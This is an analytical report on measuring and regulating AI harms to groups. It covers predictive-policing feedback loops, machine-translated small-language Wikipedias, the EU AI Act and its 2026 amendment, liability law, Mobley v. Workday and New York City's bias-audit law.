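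When crime rates differ, the process exaggerates the difference. Suppose each area starts with 10 records, and a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. If the police send out 100 patrols in each round and then update the urn, the average results are roughly these:

| Round | Patrols in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | B's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
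| 1 | 50 and 50 | 5.0 and 10.0 | 57% |
| 2 | 43 and 57 | 4.3 and 11.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 38 and 62 | 3.8 and 12.4 | 65% |
| 4 | 35 and 65 | 3.5 and 13.1 | 68% |
| 10 | 24 and 76 | 2.4 and 15.2 | 77% |

B has two-thirds of the crime, so it would get 67% of the patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. Its share passes that level after the fourth round and keeps rising towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that the same happens in the long run even if the rates are 10% and 11%.

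Residents' crime reports reduce the problem, because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries, and both reflect the true crime rates, B's share of patrols settles at about 73%, which is much better than 100% but still above 67%.

The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first neighbourhood, although drug use there would have justified 61% of patrols. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial product, the predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right share.

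Their correction discards more records from the areas that get more patrols. In round 10, B gets 76% of the patrols, so the police keep only 24% of the 15.2 crimes found there, or 3.6. They keep 76% of the 2.4 crimes found in A, or 1.8. The resulting 2-to-1 ratio matches the true rates. Dividing the crimes found in each area by its number of patrols would give the same ratio without discarding any records. The police should not apply the correction to residents' reports, because patrols don't generate them.

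In the simulations, this correction brought the results close to the right shares. But it assumes that officers record crime equally thoroughly everywhere. If they search people twice as readily in B, B will still look twice as bad as it should.

The proof and simulations show that a feedback loop can arise under plausible conditions, but they are not field evidence, so they can't show how common such loops are in real police forces. A force could look for one by choosing, say, a tenth of its patrols at random and comparing the crimes found per patrol with the software's predictions. It could also survey residents about crimes they had suffered, including unreported ones. If the software keeps sending more patrols to an area while neither measure rises, a loop is a likely explanation.

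### Machine-made text in small languages

A language belongs to all its speakers, so damage to it may not appear in any one person's results. The Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed to close the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, which has about 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives a committee member's reasons: most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

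In Eurac Research's *Greenland*, the language-rights researcher Mattia Zeba reports that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked plausible only to outsiders. Zeba also warns of a "doom loop", in which developers train new systems on bad translations and those systems produce more bad translations. Some evidence supports the separate steps of this loop, but it is uneven.

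Several studies have measured how much text in small languages comes from bots, templates or translation tools. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use on web pages, and found that about 28% of articles were near-duplicates of others. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles when the team removed exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "reference". But 113 editions in the least-resourced languages were in the highest of four quality tiers, which the researchers attribute to dedicated moderators.

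*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) as mainly the work of bots or a translation tool, compared with 13.3% of the 889 articles it checked across languages. The researchers identified bots by their usernames, so they may have missed some, and a flagged article isn't necessarily bad.

The wider web shows a similar pattern. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) studied sentences that appear online in more than one language. Sentences in the ten least-resourced languages appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten best-resourced. Few people would translate a sentence into so many languages by hand, so machine translation is the likely reason.

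AI text is not mainly a problem of small languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text grew faster among English-only pages than among pages without English. The pages without English include both large and small languages, so the result is weak evidence about Greenlandic in particular.

There is also some evidence that poor text makes models worse. Tatariya and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered Wikipedia text. The models trained on filtered text mostly did as well or better, with the largest gains for the lower-quality editions. Developers can therefore weaken the loop by cleaning their data, but a filter that looks for duplicates won't catch nonsense that appears only once. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) instead used data about each article to detect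 translations made from templates in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia.

The evidence is weakest on whether any of this changes how people use their language. Zeba argues that bad text undermines the use of Greenlandic, but offers no measurements. Researchers could repeatedly survey speakers about which language they use to search the web, write messages and get help from chatbots.

### Public image and trust

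Harm to a group's public image is harder to demonstrate. In the dialect tests described earlier, models linked African American English with negative adjectives, but the tests did not measure users' opinions. Researchers could measure this harm by showing randomly chosen readers typical AI portrayals of the group and comparing their views with those of readers who saw none. Such an experiment would capture only a short-term effect, whereas the damage may come from years of exposure.

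Trust in a service is easier to study because it affects what people do. Smuha suggests that monitors break abstract interests into concrete elements, as existing indexes do for the rule of law. For a benefits office, one such element is take-up, the share of eligible people who apply. If a fraud-detection system wrongly accuses some claimants, their neighbours may stop applying. This would not appear in the system's records, because the system only assesses people who apply.

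### Area rates, comparisons and testimony

Suppose a district introduces such a system, and a similar district doesn't:

| District | Take-up before | Take-up after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 80% | 71% | −9 points |
| Without the system | 78% | 75% | −3 points |

The take-up rate for a whole area is the simplest measure, and it includes people who never dealt with the system. A drop of 9 points is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause or who has stopped applying. Everyone might be slightly less willing to apply, or take-up might have fallen from 80% to 20% in a minority that makes up 15% of eligible people and stayed the same for everyone else. Either could produce the same 9-point drop, so area rates need to be tested by subgroup too.

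Comparison with the other district helps estimate how much of the fall the system caused. Take-up fell by 3 points there without the system, so the estimated effect is −9 − (−3) = −6 points, or 600 fewer applicants for every 10,000 eligible people. This assumes that take-up in the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Analysts can check whether the districts moved together in earlier years, but they can't rule out a local event, such as the closure of an advice centre. Comparing several districts that use the system with several that don't makes a local event less likely to explain the result.

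Community testimony can explain why people stopped applying, and it can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. Like complaints, it may come from people who aren't typical, so interviewers should also seek out people who have never applied. It also cannot show how much of a district-wide change the system caused.

Only members of a community can measure the harm to some of its shared goods. An outsider can count duplicate articles on the Greenlandic Wikipedia but can't tell whether an original one makes sense. If fluent speakers read 200 randomly chosen articles and find 60 of them unintelligible, the true share is probably between 24% and 36%. Checking all of Wikipedia's roughly 340 active languages this way would be expensive, but checking a single edition before training a model on it would not be.

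It makes sense to use testimony first to decide what to measure, then area rates to see how widespread the problem is, and then comparisons between areas to estimate the system's effect. As with the clinic's receptionists, the office has to collect the earlier figures before it introduces the system.

### Many causes and many providers

A critic could object that communities change for many reasons, and that nobody can isolate the effect of one system. In Greenland, for example, Danish is the main language of upper secondary schools and dominates public administration. The Greenlandic Wikipedia had only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades, and might have failed even without machine translation. Blaming AI for the state of the language would go well beyond the evidence.

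But testers only need to estimate what would have been different without the system, not explain everything that happens to a community. The people who introduce the system can make that easier. If a government introduces benefits software in a few randomly chosen districts at a time, testers can fairly compare those districts with the rest. Where no such comparison is possible, as with a chatbot released worldwide on the same day, testers can still study single steps, as Tatariya and colleagues did when they trained models with and without the suspect text. The objection is strongest for slow harms to things that exist only once, such as a language, where the uncertainty may never go away.

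Another objection is that no single provider controls the total effect. Suppose five navigation apps each send 100 cars an hour down a street that can carry 300. Each app would pass a test of its own traffic, but together they send 500. Smuha describes this "many hands" problem at three levels: components interact within a system, staff share decisions within an organisation, and many organisations use similar systems at once.

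The objection is a good reason not to hold one app responsible for all 500 cars, but traffic on the street still needs a limit. The local authority can count the cars and require each app to reduce its share. Smuha similarly proposes a public body to monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment.

A single vendor sometimes has the data to measure much of the total. An employer that uses pymetrics doesn't know who else has rejected an applicant, but pymetrics does, so it could calculate how often applicants are rejected by every one of its clients they apply to. That figure would leave out employers that use other vendors. Bommasani and colleagues warn that counting vendors wouldn't show how many people are rejected everywhere either, because models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data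 or an underlying model. They suggest that public agencies obtain vendors' records and, where privacy prevents them from linking a person's results across employers, track how long people spend looking for work.

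## Group harms in product-safety law

Product-safety law, which legislators developed for things such as toys, lifts and medical devices, already lets public authorities demand a manufacturer's records and take a dangerous product off the market. The European Union has extended this approach to AI systems that may violate people's rights. The United States relies mostly on discrimination law, with separate rules for medical devices.

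### How European product-safety law works

European law usually sets goals for a product and leaves the technical details to others. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the process:

1. Legislation sets essential requirements, the goals that a product must meet.
2. At the European Commission's request, private standards bodies write harmonised standards, which turn the goals into methods and limits.
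3. The maker carries out a conformity assessment. For some products, a notified body (an outside organisation, usually private, that a government has designated) must do this.
4. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU.
5. Market surveillance authorities check products on sale. They can order a maker to repair a product, stop selling it or recall it from users.

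An essential requirement for a pulse oximeter might be that it is accurate enough for medical use, and a standard could turn this into a limit on average error. An oximeter that meets the limit then gets the presumption of conformity, even if it reads too high on dark skin.

Makers can ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but this is so much harder that Gornet and Maxwell regard standards as almost compulsory in practice. They also point out that the CE mark is not government approval. Some breast implants and glucose monitors with the mark were seriously defective.

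### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its main duties to two categories of high-risk AI systems. The first covers listed uses, such as hiring, public benefits, credit scoring and some police work. The second covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment.

| Duty | Who must do it | Does it demand results by group? |
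|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Not expressly, but the provider must consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Provider | No, but the data must suit the groups on whom the system will be used |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider | Yes, it must give the accuracy for specific groups |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Only "when appropriate" |
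| Accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | No |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | No, but it must list the groups affected and the risks to them |

Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, so in the earlier benefits example it could set a 5% limit on overall errors and pass a system that gets 20% of group B's claims wrong. An authority might decide that the provider had ignored a foreseeable risk, but the Act gives no numerical limit for deciding this.

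The data rules address several of the faults that testers look for. Data must be "sufficiently representative", have suitable statistical properties for the people concerned, and take account of the place and setting where the system will operate (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Providers must look for biases and gaps. They must also state what they assume the data measures, which could expose a proxy label such as cost. However, good data doesn't guarantee equal results, as the chest X-ray models trained on racially balanced images showed.

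Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs, as happens in the predictive-policing loop.

The documentation rule comes closest to mandatory subgroup testing, but it doesn't list the groups to test or set a minimum sample size. A provider could report accuracy for men and women and leave out people with a strong accent. Providers also have to show the documentation only to authorities, not to the public.

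Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. Before first using a system, the organisations covered must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. A benefits office could comply by writing that its system may wrongly flag people with limited Dutch more often than others, without measuring how often it does.

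Providers assess most of the listed uses themselves. Among these uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. Gornet and Maxwell question whether a company can legitimately judge its own product's risk to people's rights without outside oversight.

Authorities have stronger powers after release. Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It could use this power against hiring software that met every standard but kept rejecting one group without good reason. But none of these rules requires anyone to assess the combined effects of several providers' systems on a community.

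### Later deadlines and wider permission to test

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed making the start depend on whether standards were ready, but the Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

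A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (The original Act gave older systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.) This exemption works poorly for systems whose training data becomes outdated. For example, hiring software first sold in November 2027 but trained on records from 2019 can become less accurate for some groups every year without any change to its design. Retraining it on newer records might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties, so the provider has a reason not to retrain it.

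The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. EU data-protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer, for example, can now use such data to test software it has bought.

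Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for these additional organisations to look for bias. High-risk providers will still have to do so under Article 10. Anyone who uses the permission must meet strict conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use, controls access and protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms.
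- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The Commission had proposed allowing such use where "necessary". The final text requires it to be "strictly necessary", which the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

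The safeguards reduce the risk that a record of people's ethnicity or health will be misused, but two of them make testing harder. A provider must delete the data after correcting a bias, so it has to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties could also keep out an independent auditor, unless the auditor counts as working on the provider's behalf. Guidance on whether auditors count would help.

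### The draft standards on bias and datasets

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for managing bias (prEN 18283) and for the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284). Neither gives a presumption of conformity yet. In mid-2026, CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* described the bias standard as in development, with a working draft in circulation. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026, but the page already showed that date in May, so it may only be a target. In August, DIN listed no published draft of the dataset standard.

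Other standards for the Act are further along. National bodies finished voting on the quality management standard in June 2026, although iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes emergency measures to speed up the work, including publishing standards without a formal vote. Faster publication helps providers, but skipping the vote removes a chance for critics to object.

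According to StandICT's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the dataset standard will define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport, who convenes the drafting group, presented an outline in June 2025 with sections on raw data, labels, the independence of test data, and maintenance, including when to retire a dataset. These measures and sections could help testers find groups missing from the data, proxy labels and outdated records.

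The bias standard will set requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or algorithm design. In the outline, Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measuring bias. Neither the published scope nor the outline sets a minimum result for any group or a maximum gap between groups.

The scope also mentions bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. That wording would be a serious weakness if the final standard relied on it. A company that never specified that its phone system should understand stroke patients could argue that the system's failure to understand them wasn't unwanted bias. The scope uses the word "includes", so the standard may also cover other bias. A better definition would also include disadvantages that are unacceptable to the people affected or under the law.

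The drafters left out the rules on sensitive data. Davenport explained that these rules gave permission rather than imposing a requirement, and that the committee lacked the expertise to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary". Many more organisations can now use that permission, so the lack of guidance matters more than it did in 2025.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that a vague standard would give providers little guidance, while a very prescriptive one couldn't suit the variety of AI systems and social values. An existing technical specification on unwanted bias, adapted from an international one, largely avoids the dispute over what bias is. Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle that dispute alone, or that groups with conflicting interests could reach a consensus.

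### When victims can claim compensation

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
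- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

The directive's preamble states that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses shouldn't by themselves trigger liability. If software misinterprets a stroke patient's call and the delay causes further brain damage, the patient may have a claim. If hiring software rejects a qualified applicant because of her age, her lost salary isn't enough for a claim, but she might have one if she can prove that the discrimination caused a recognised psychiatric illness.

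The directive can still help groups that suffer physical harm. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the needs of the group it was intended for. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A provider's failure to test a medical system on older patients could therefore support a claim by one of them.

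A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including some for discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

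People can still sue under discrimination law. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But an applicant who can't see other people's results may struggle to establish those facts. The abandoned directive's disclosure rules would have eased this problem.

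### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The FDA reviews many AI medical devices before sale, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that makers report performance for subgroups defined by traits such as age, sex and race. Such guidance isn't binding. The agency's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 still include guidance on AI.

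Disparate-impact law is the main tool against group harms in hiring. It can make an employer liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer can justify the practice. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The EEOC's vote to rescind the four-fifths rule follows the same policy. The order doesn't repeal the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still sue, but now without the help of government investigators.

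Some states have tried to fill the gap. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 so that they could revise it in another session. Connecticut has taken a narrower approach. Since October 2026, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This rule doesn't help applicants find out what the software did.

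Federal law could also override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the order criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing or enforcing one.

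### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of a vendor's responsibility is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Workday replies that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions.

The court let the case proceed because Workday may count as the employers' "agent". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to the software part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If that argument succeeds at trial, vendors of similar products could be liable even though they are not the employers.

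In May 2025 the court provisionally let people with age claims join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while a California district court rejected it in 2017. The judge in Workday's case allowed the claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

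On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse the wider group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its software scored most of those who joined. The three disputed features came from two companies, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data disclosed in the case does not include it.

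Workday also points out that plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because people mostly join such a case after being turned down. If the software raised older applicants' rejection rate from 85% to 95%, those who joined would still describe rejections from both kinds of employer. The court would need to know how often younger and older applicants for similar jobs succeeded at each kind of employer.

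The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, but the case shows how hard it is to reconstruct a group test years later if nobody kept the necessary records.

### Can product-safety law protect rights?

Some legal scholars doubt that the European approach can work for discrimination. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as combining product safety with fundamental-rights protection, two traditions with different structures, and warn that the combination can fail if authorities ignore those differences. They are partly concerned about path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they were built to. For example, an authority used to checking whether a machine catches fire may look for something similar to measure in a hiring system and overlook whether rejected applicants can challenge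 a decision.

Gornet and Maxwell go further, arguing that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights. A laboratory can test whether a material withstands a certain temperature, but whether unequal treatment is unlawful depends on the situation, and a judge may have to decide. Fairness measures also conflict, so choosing one for a standard is a political decision. Industry dominates the bodies that would write such a standard, and people affected by AI have no role in them. A company whose system met a fairness threshold could also call it "fair enough".

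They therefore want standards to define measures, testing methods and good management, but not to set acceptable levels of unfairness or trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. For example, a standard could specify how every maker of face-recognition software should calculate error rates by group, and leave regulators and judges to decide whether the rates are acceptable.

The argument is more convincing about who should make these choices than about thresholds. Physical safety involves value judgements too. For pulse oximeters, the FDA's proposed limit of 1.5 points on differences between skin tones implies that some extra missed cases are acceptable. The greater difficulty is that hiring often has no known right answer to test against, whereas a blood sample shows whether an oximeter was wrong.

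A law can ban systems that fall below a minimum for any group and still let people sue over those that pass. The AI Act's presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements, so it doesn't protect an employer from a discrimination claim. Legislators could state explicitly that a certificate is no defence to such a claim, much as Connecticut has stated that using AI is no defence.

Supporters of the product-safety approach can also argue that it supplements discrimination law. People usually sue after they have been harmed, and they need evidence that the company controls. Product-safety law can require a company to test before release, keep the results and show them to an authority. The authority can then order a repair or recall that protects everyone, including people who never knew that software had rejected them. If the parties in *Mobley v. Workday* had had such test records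 from the start, they would have had less to dispute.

These benefits depend on authorities using their powers and the records including results for each group. Product-safety law is therefore best used to produce evidence and remove clearly inadequate systems, while courts and legislators decide the harder questions about equal treatment.

### Requiring and publishing results by group

A duty to publish results by group is the easiest extension to justify, because providers of high-risk systems will already have to document accuracy for specific groups. The law could require a standard table showing each group tested, the number of people in it, the false positive and false negative rates, and the range of uncertainty. It could also require providers to name the groups they haven't tested. Voluntary reporting has worked badly, as the review of commercial radiology products showed.

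The main cost is finding enough people. If a system's error rate is about 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

people in each group, or 3,840 for ten separate groups. This is manageable for a large company but could be expensive for a small one. The 2026 amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The form should keep the table of group results, since a group can suffer just as much from a small company's product. Several companies could share the cost of a test panel.

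A fixed legal list of groups would soon be incomplete. Legislators could instead require a short common list for each use, plus any group that the provider's risk analysis or complaints identify as likely to be affected.

### Pass marks for particular products

Mandatory pass marks for each group suit only some products, such as medical devices and speech recognisers, where testers can establish the right answer and the harm from an error is clear. A law might, for example, require a system to catch at least 95% of urgent calls from every group, and require the test to include enough people from each group to show that it does. A general rule for hiring software would be harder to defend, because a low impact ratio is a reason to investigate the software but doesn't prove that it is unfair.

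A public body should set the minimum pass mark for groups. Gornet and Maxwell note that neither the European Parliament nor member states can veto harmonised standards. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, so a politically responsible body would at least make the choice. A delegated act might be better. The Commission writes these rules under powers granted by legislation, and the Parliament or the Council can block them. The Act would need an amendment to allow this for group pass marks.

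Floors could delay useful systems, especially for small groups that are expensive to test, so authorities would need the power to allow limited releases like the one suggested for the clinic.

### Surveillance across deployers

Some faults are too rare for a single deployer to notice. Suppose 40 benefits offices use the same system, each handles 500 correct claims a year from group B, and the system wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 of them. Each office would average one such case every two years, and about 61% of offices would see none in a given year. All the offices together would have about 20 cases a year, enough for an authority to see a pattern.

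The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, partly with data from deployers. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for the monitoring plan, but the Commission must publish a voluntary one by September 2027. Under that template, deployers could report the same few figures for each group, such as how many people the system assessed, how many it turned down and how many decisions staff later reversed. Legislators could make these figures compulsory if few companies reported them.

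Divided supervision could make group harms harder to address. The EU's AI Office is responsible for many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise most of the organisations that use them. An equality body that wants a system's documentation under the AI Act must request it from the market surveillance authority. Someone would need a clear duty to combine figures across these bodies.

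Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data doesn't stop employers from reporting selection rates, because calculating a rate takes only totals. An employer can report that it selected 14 of 40 applicants from a group without sharing anyone's record. But totals can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. To find out, an authority would have to link individual applications across employers, using pseudonyms and recorded outcomes. It could count the people rejected by every employer without knowing anyone's ethnicity, but comparing ethnic groups would require a new legal exception for sharing sensitive data with the authority.

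## Commissioning and judging an independent audit

A table of results by group is only as reliable as the testing behind it. With an independent audit, customers, regulators and the public shouldn't have to take a company's word for those results. But whoever commissions the audit usually decides what the auditor can examine and who may read the report.

### Who sees, pays and publishes

| Who conducts the audit | What they can usually see | Who pays | Who decides whether to publish |
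|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's staff | The model, its training data and often results from many customers | The maker | The maker |
| The customer's staff | Their own cases, the system's outputs and what happened next | The customer | The customer, if its contract with the maker allows |
| A hired outsider | Whatever the contract allows | The maker or the customer | Usually the client |
| An uninvited outsider, such as a journalist | Outputs, public documents and records that people hand over | A newsroom, charity or research grant | The outsider |

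Developers know their systems best, but they also choose what to test for. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had published of their own language models. The audits contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination. To varying extents, 17 of these assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech.

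Most users have no such intent. When researchers asked a model for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, it made John the star and Maria, who had just moved from Mexico, the struggling one. An evaluation that counts refusals or toxic words would pass that story. The review covers older models, so it isn't evidence of what the companies test now.

An independent audit fills this gap only if the contract covers group harms. Otherwise, even an evaluator with full access to the model and complete freedom to publish could spend the whole audit testing for cyberattack risks.

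Payment creates another problem, because an auditor who often fails clients may lose business. The pymetrics audits show how much the terms of an audit matter. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models, while Bommasani and colleagues later obtained records for 1,746 positions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that pymetrics shared those records voluntarily, under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They want a legal right of access like the one that lets academics study large online platforms in the EU.

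Until such a right exists, a customer can use its own contracts to fix the audit fee in advance, let the auditor choose the cases, and allow publication whatever the result. The contract can let the maker remove trade secrets, but not findings, before publication.

### Outputs, records and the model itself

An auditor who can see only a system's outputs can submit invented cases, such as pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, to check whether the system treats them differently. But this test would have missed the fault in the care-management software described earlier, which didn't use race as an input. Changing only a patient's race would have left the score the same.

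Obermeyer and colleagues found that fault by using records of real decisions to compare the software's scores with patients' later health. Such records also show which people the system affects and how often staff overrule it. They are less useful for identifying causes, and they omit anyone who never applied or never got an appointment.

An auditor who has the model and its training data can look for the cause of a bias and try a repair, such as training on a different label. Even with this access, the auditor can't tell how a system will behave in use. Amsterdam's developers had full access to Smart Check's design and data, and the bias still reversed in the live pilot.

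For a system already in use, decision records are usually the most valuable of the three for measuring harm to groups. A buyer choosing a new system has no decision records yet, so it should ask for another customer's and find out how that customer's population differs from its own.

### What New York City requires

The main test of mandatory bias audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the same duties in August 2026.

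Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain the calculations in *Auditing the Audits*. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

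The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The scoring rate can also fail to show disparities in the employer's actual decisions. Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply, and 500 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 140 from group A and 60 from group B, the interview rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43.

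City rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. According to the law firm Ogletree, an employer can rely on such an audit only if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The employer doesn't have to contribute much data. If it supplies 1% of each group's records and rejects everyone in group B, while all the others select half of each group, the pooled ratio is still about 0.99. The guidance also doesn't rule out pooling data from different jobs, and Lichtenberg reports that the pymetrics researchers thought it seemed to call for this.

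### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates.

These figures don't show that the rest broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have sent notices by email. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. Under the city's rules, it is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, but it would apply if the employer reversed those weights. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody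 outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more. The published results may therefore come disproportionately from employers with better results.

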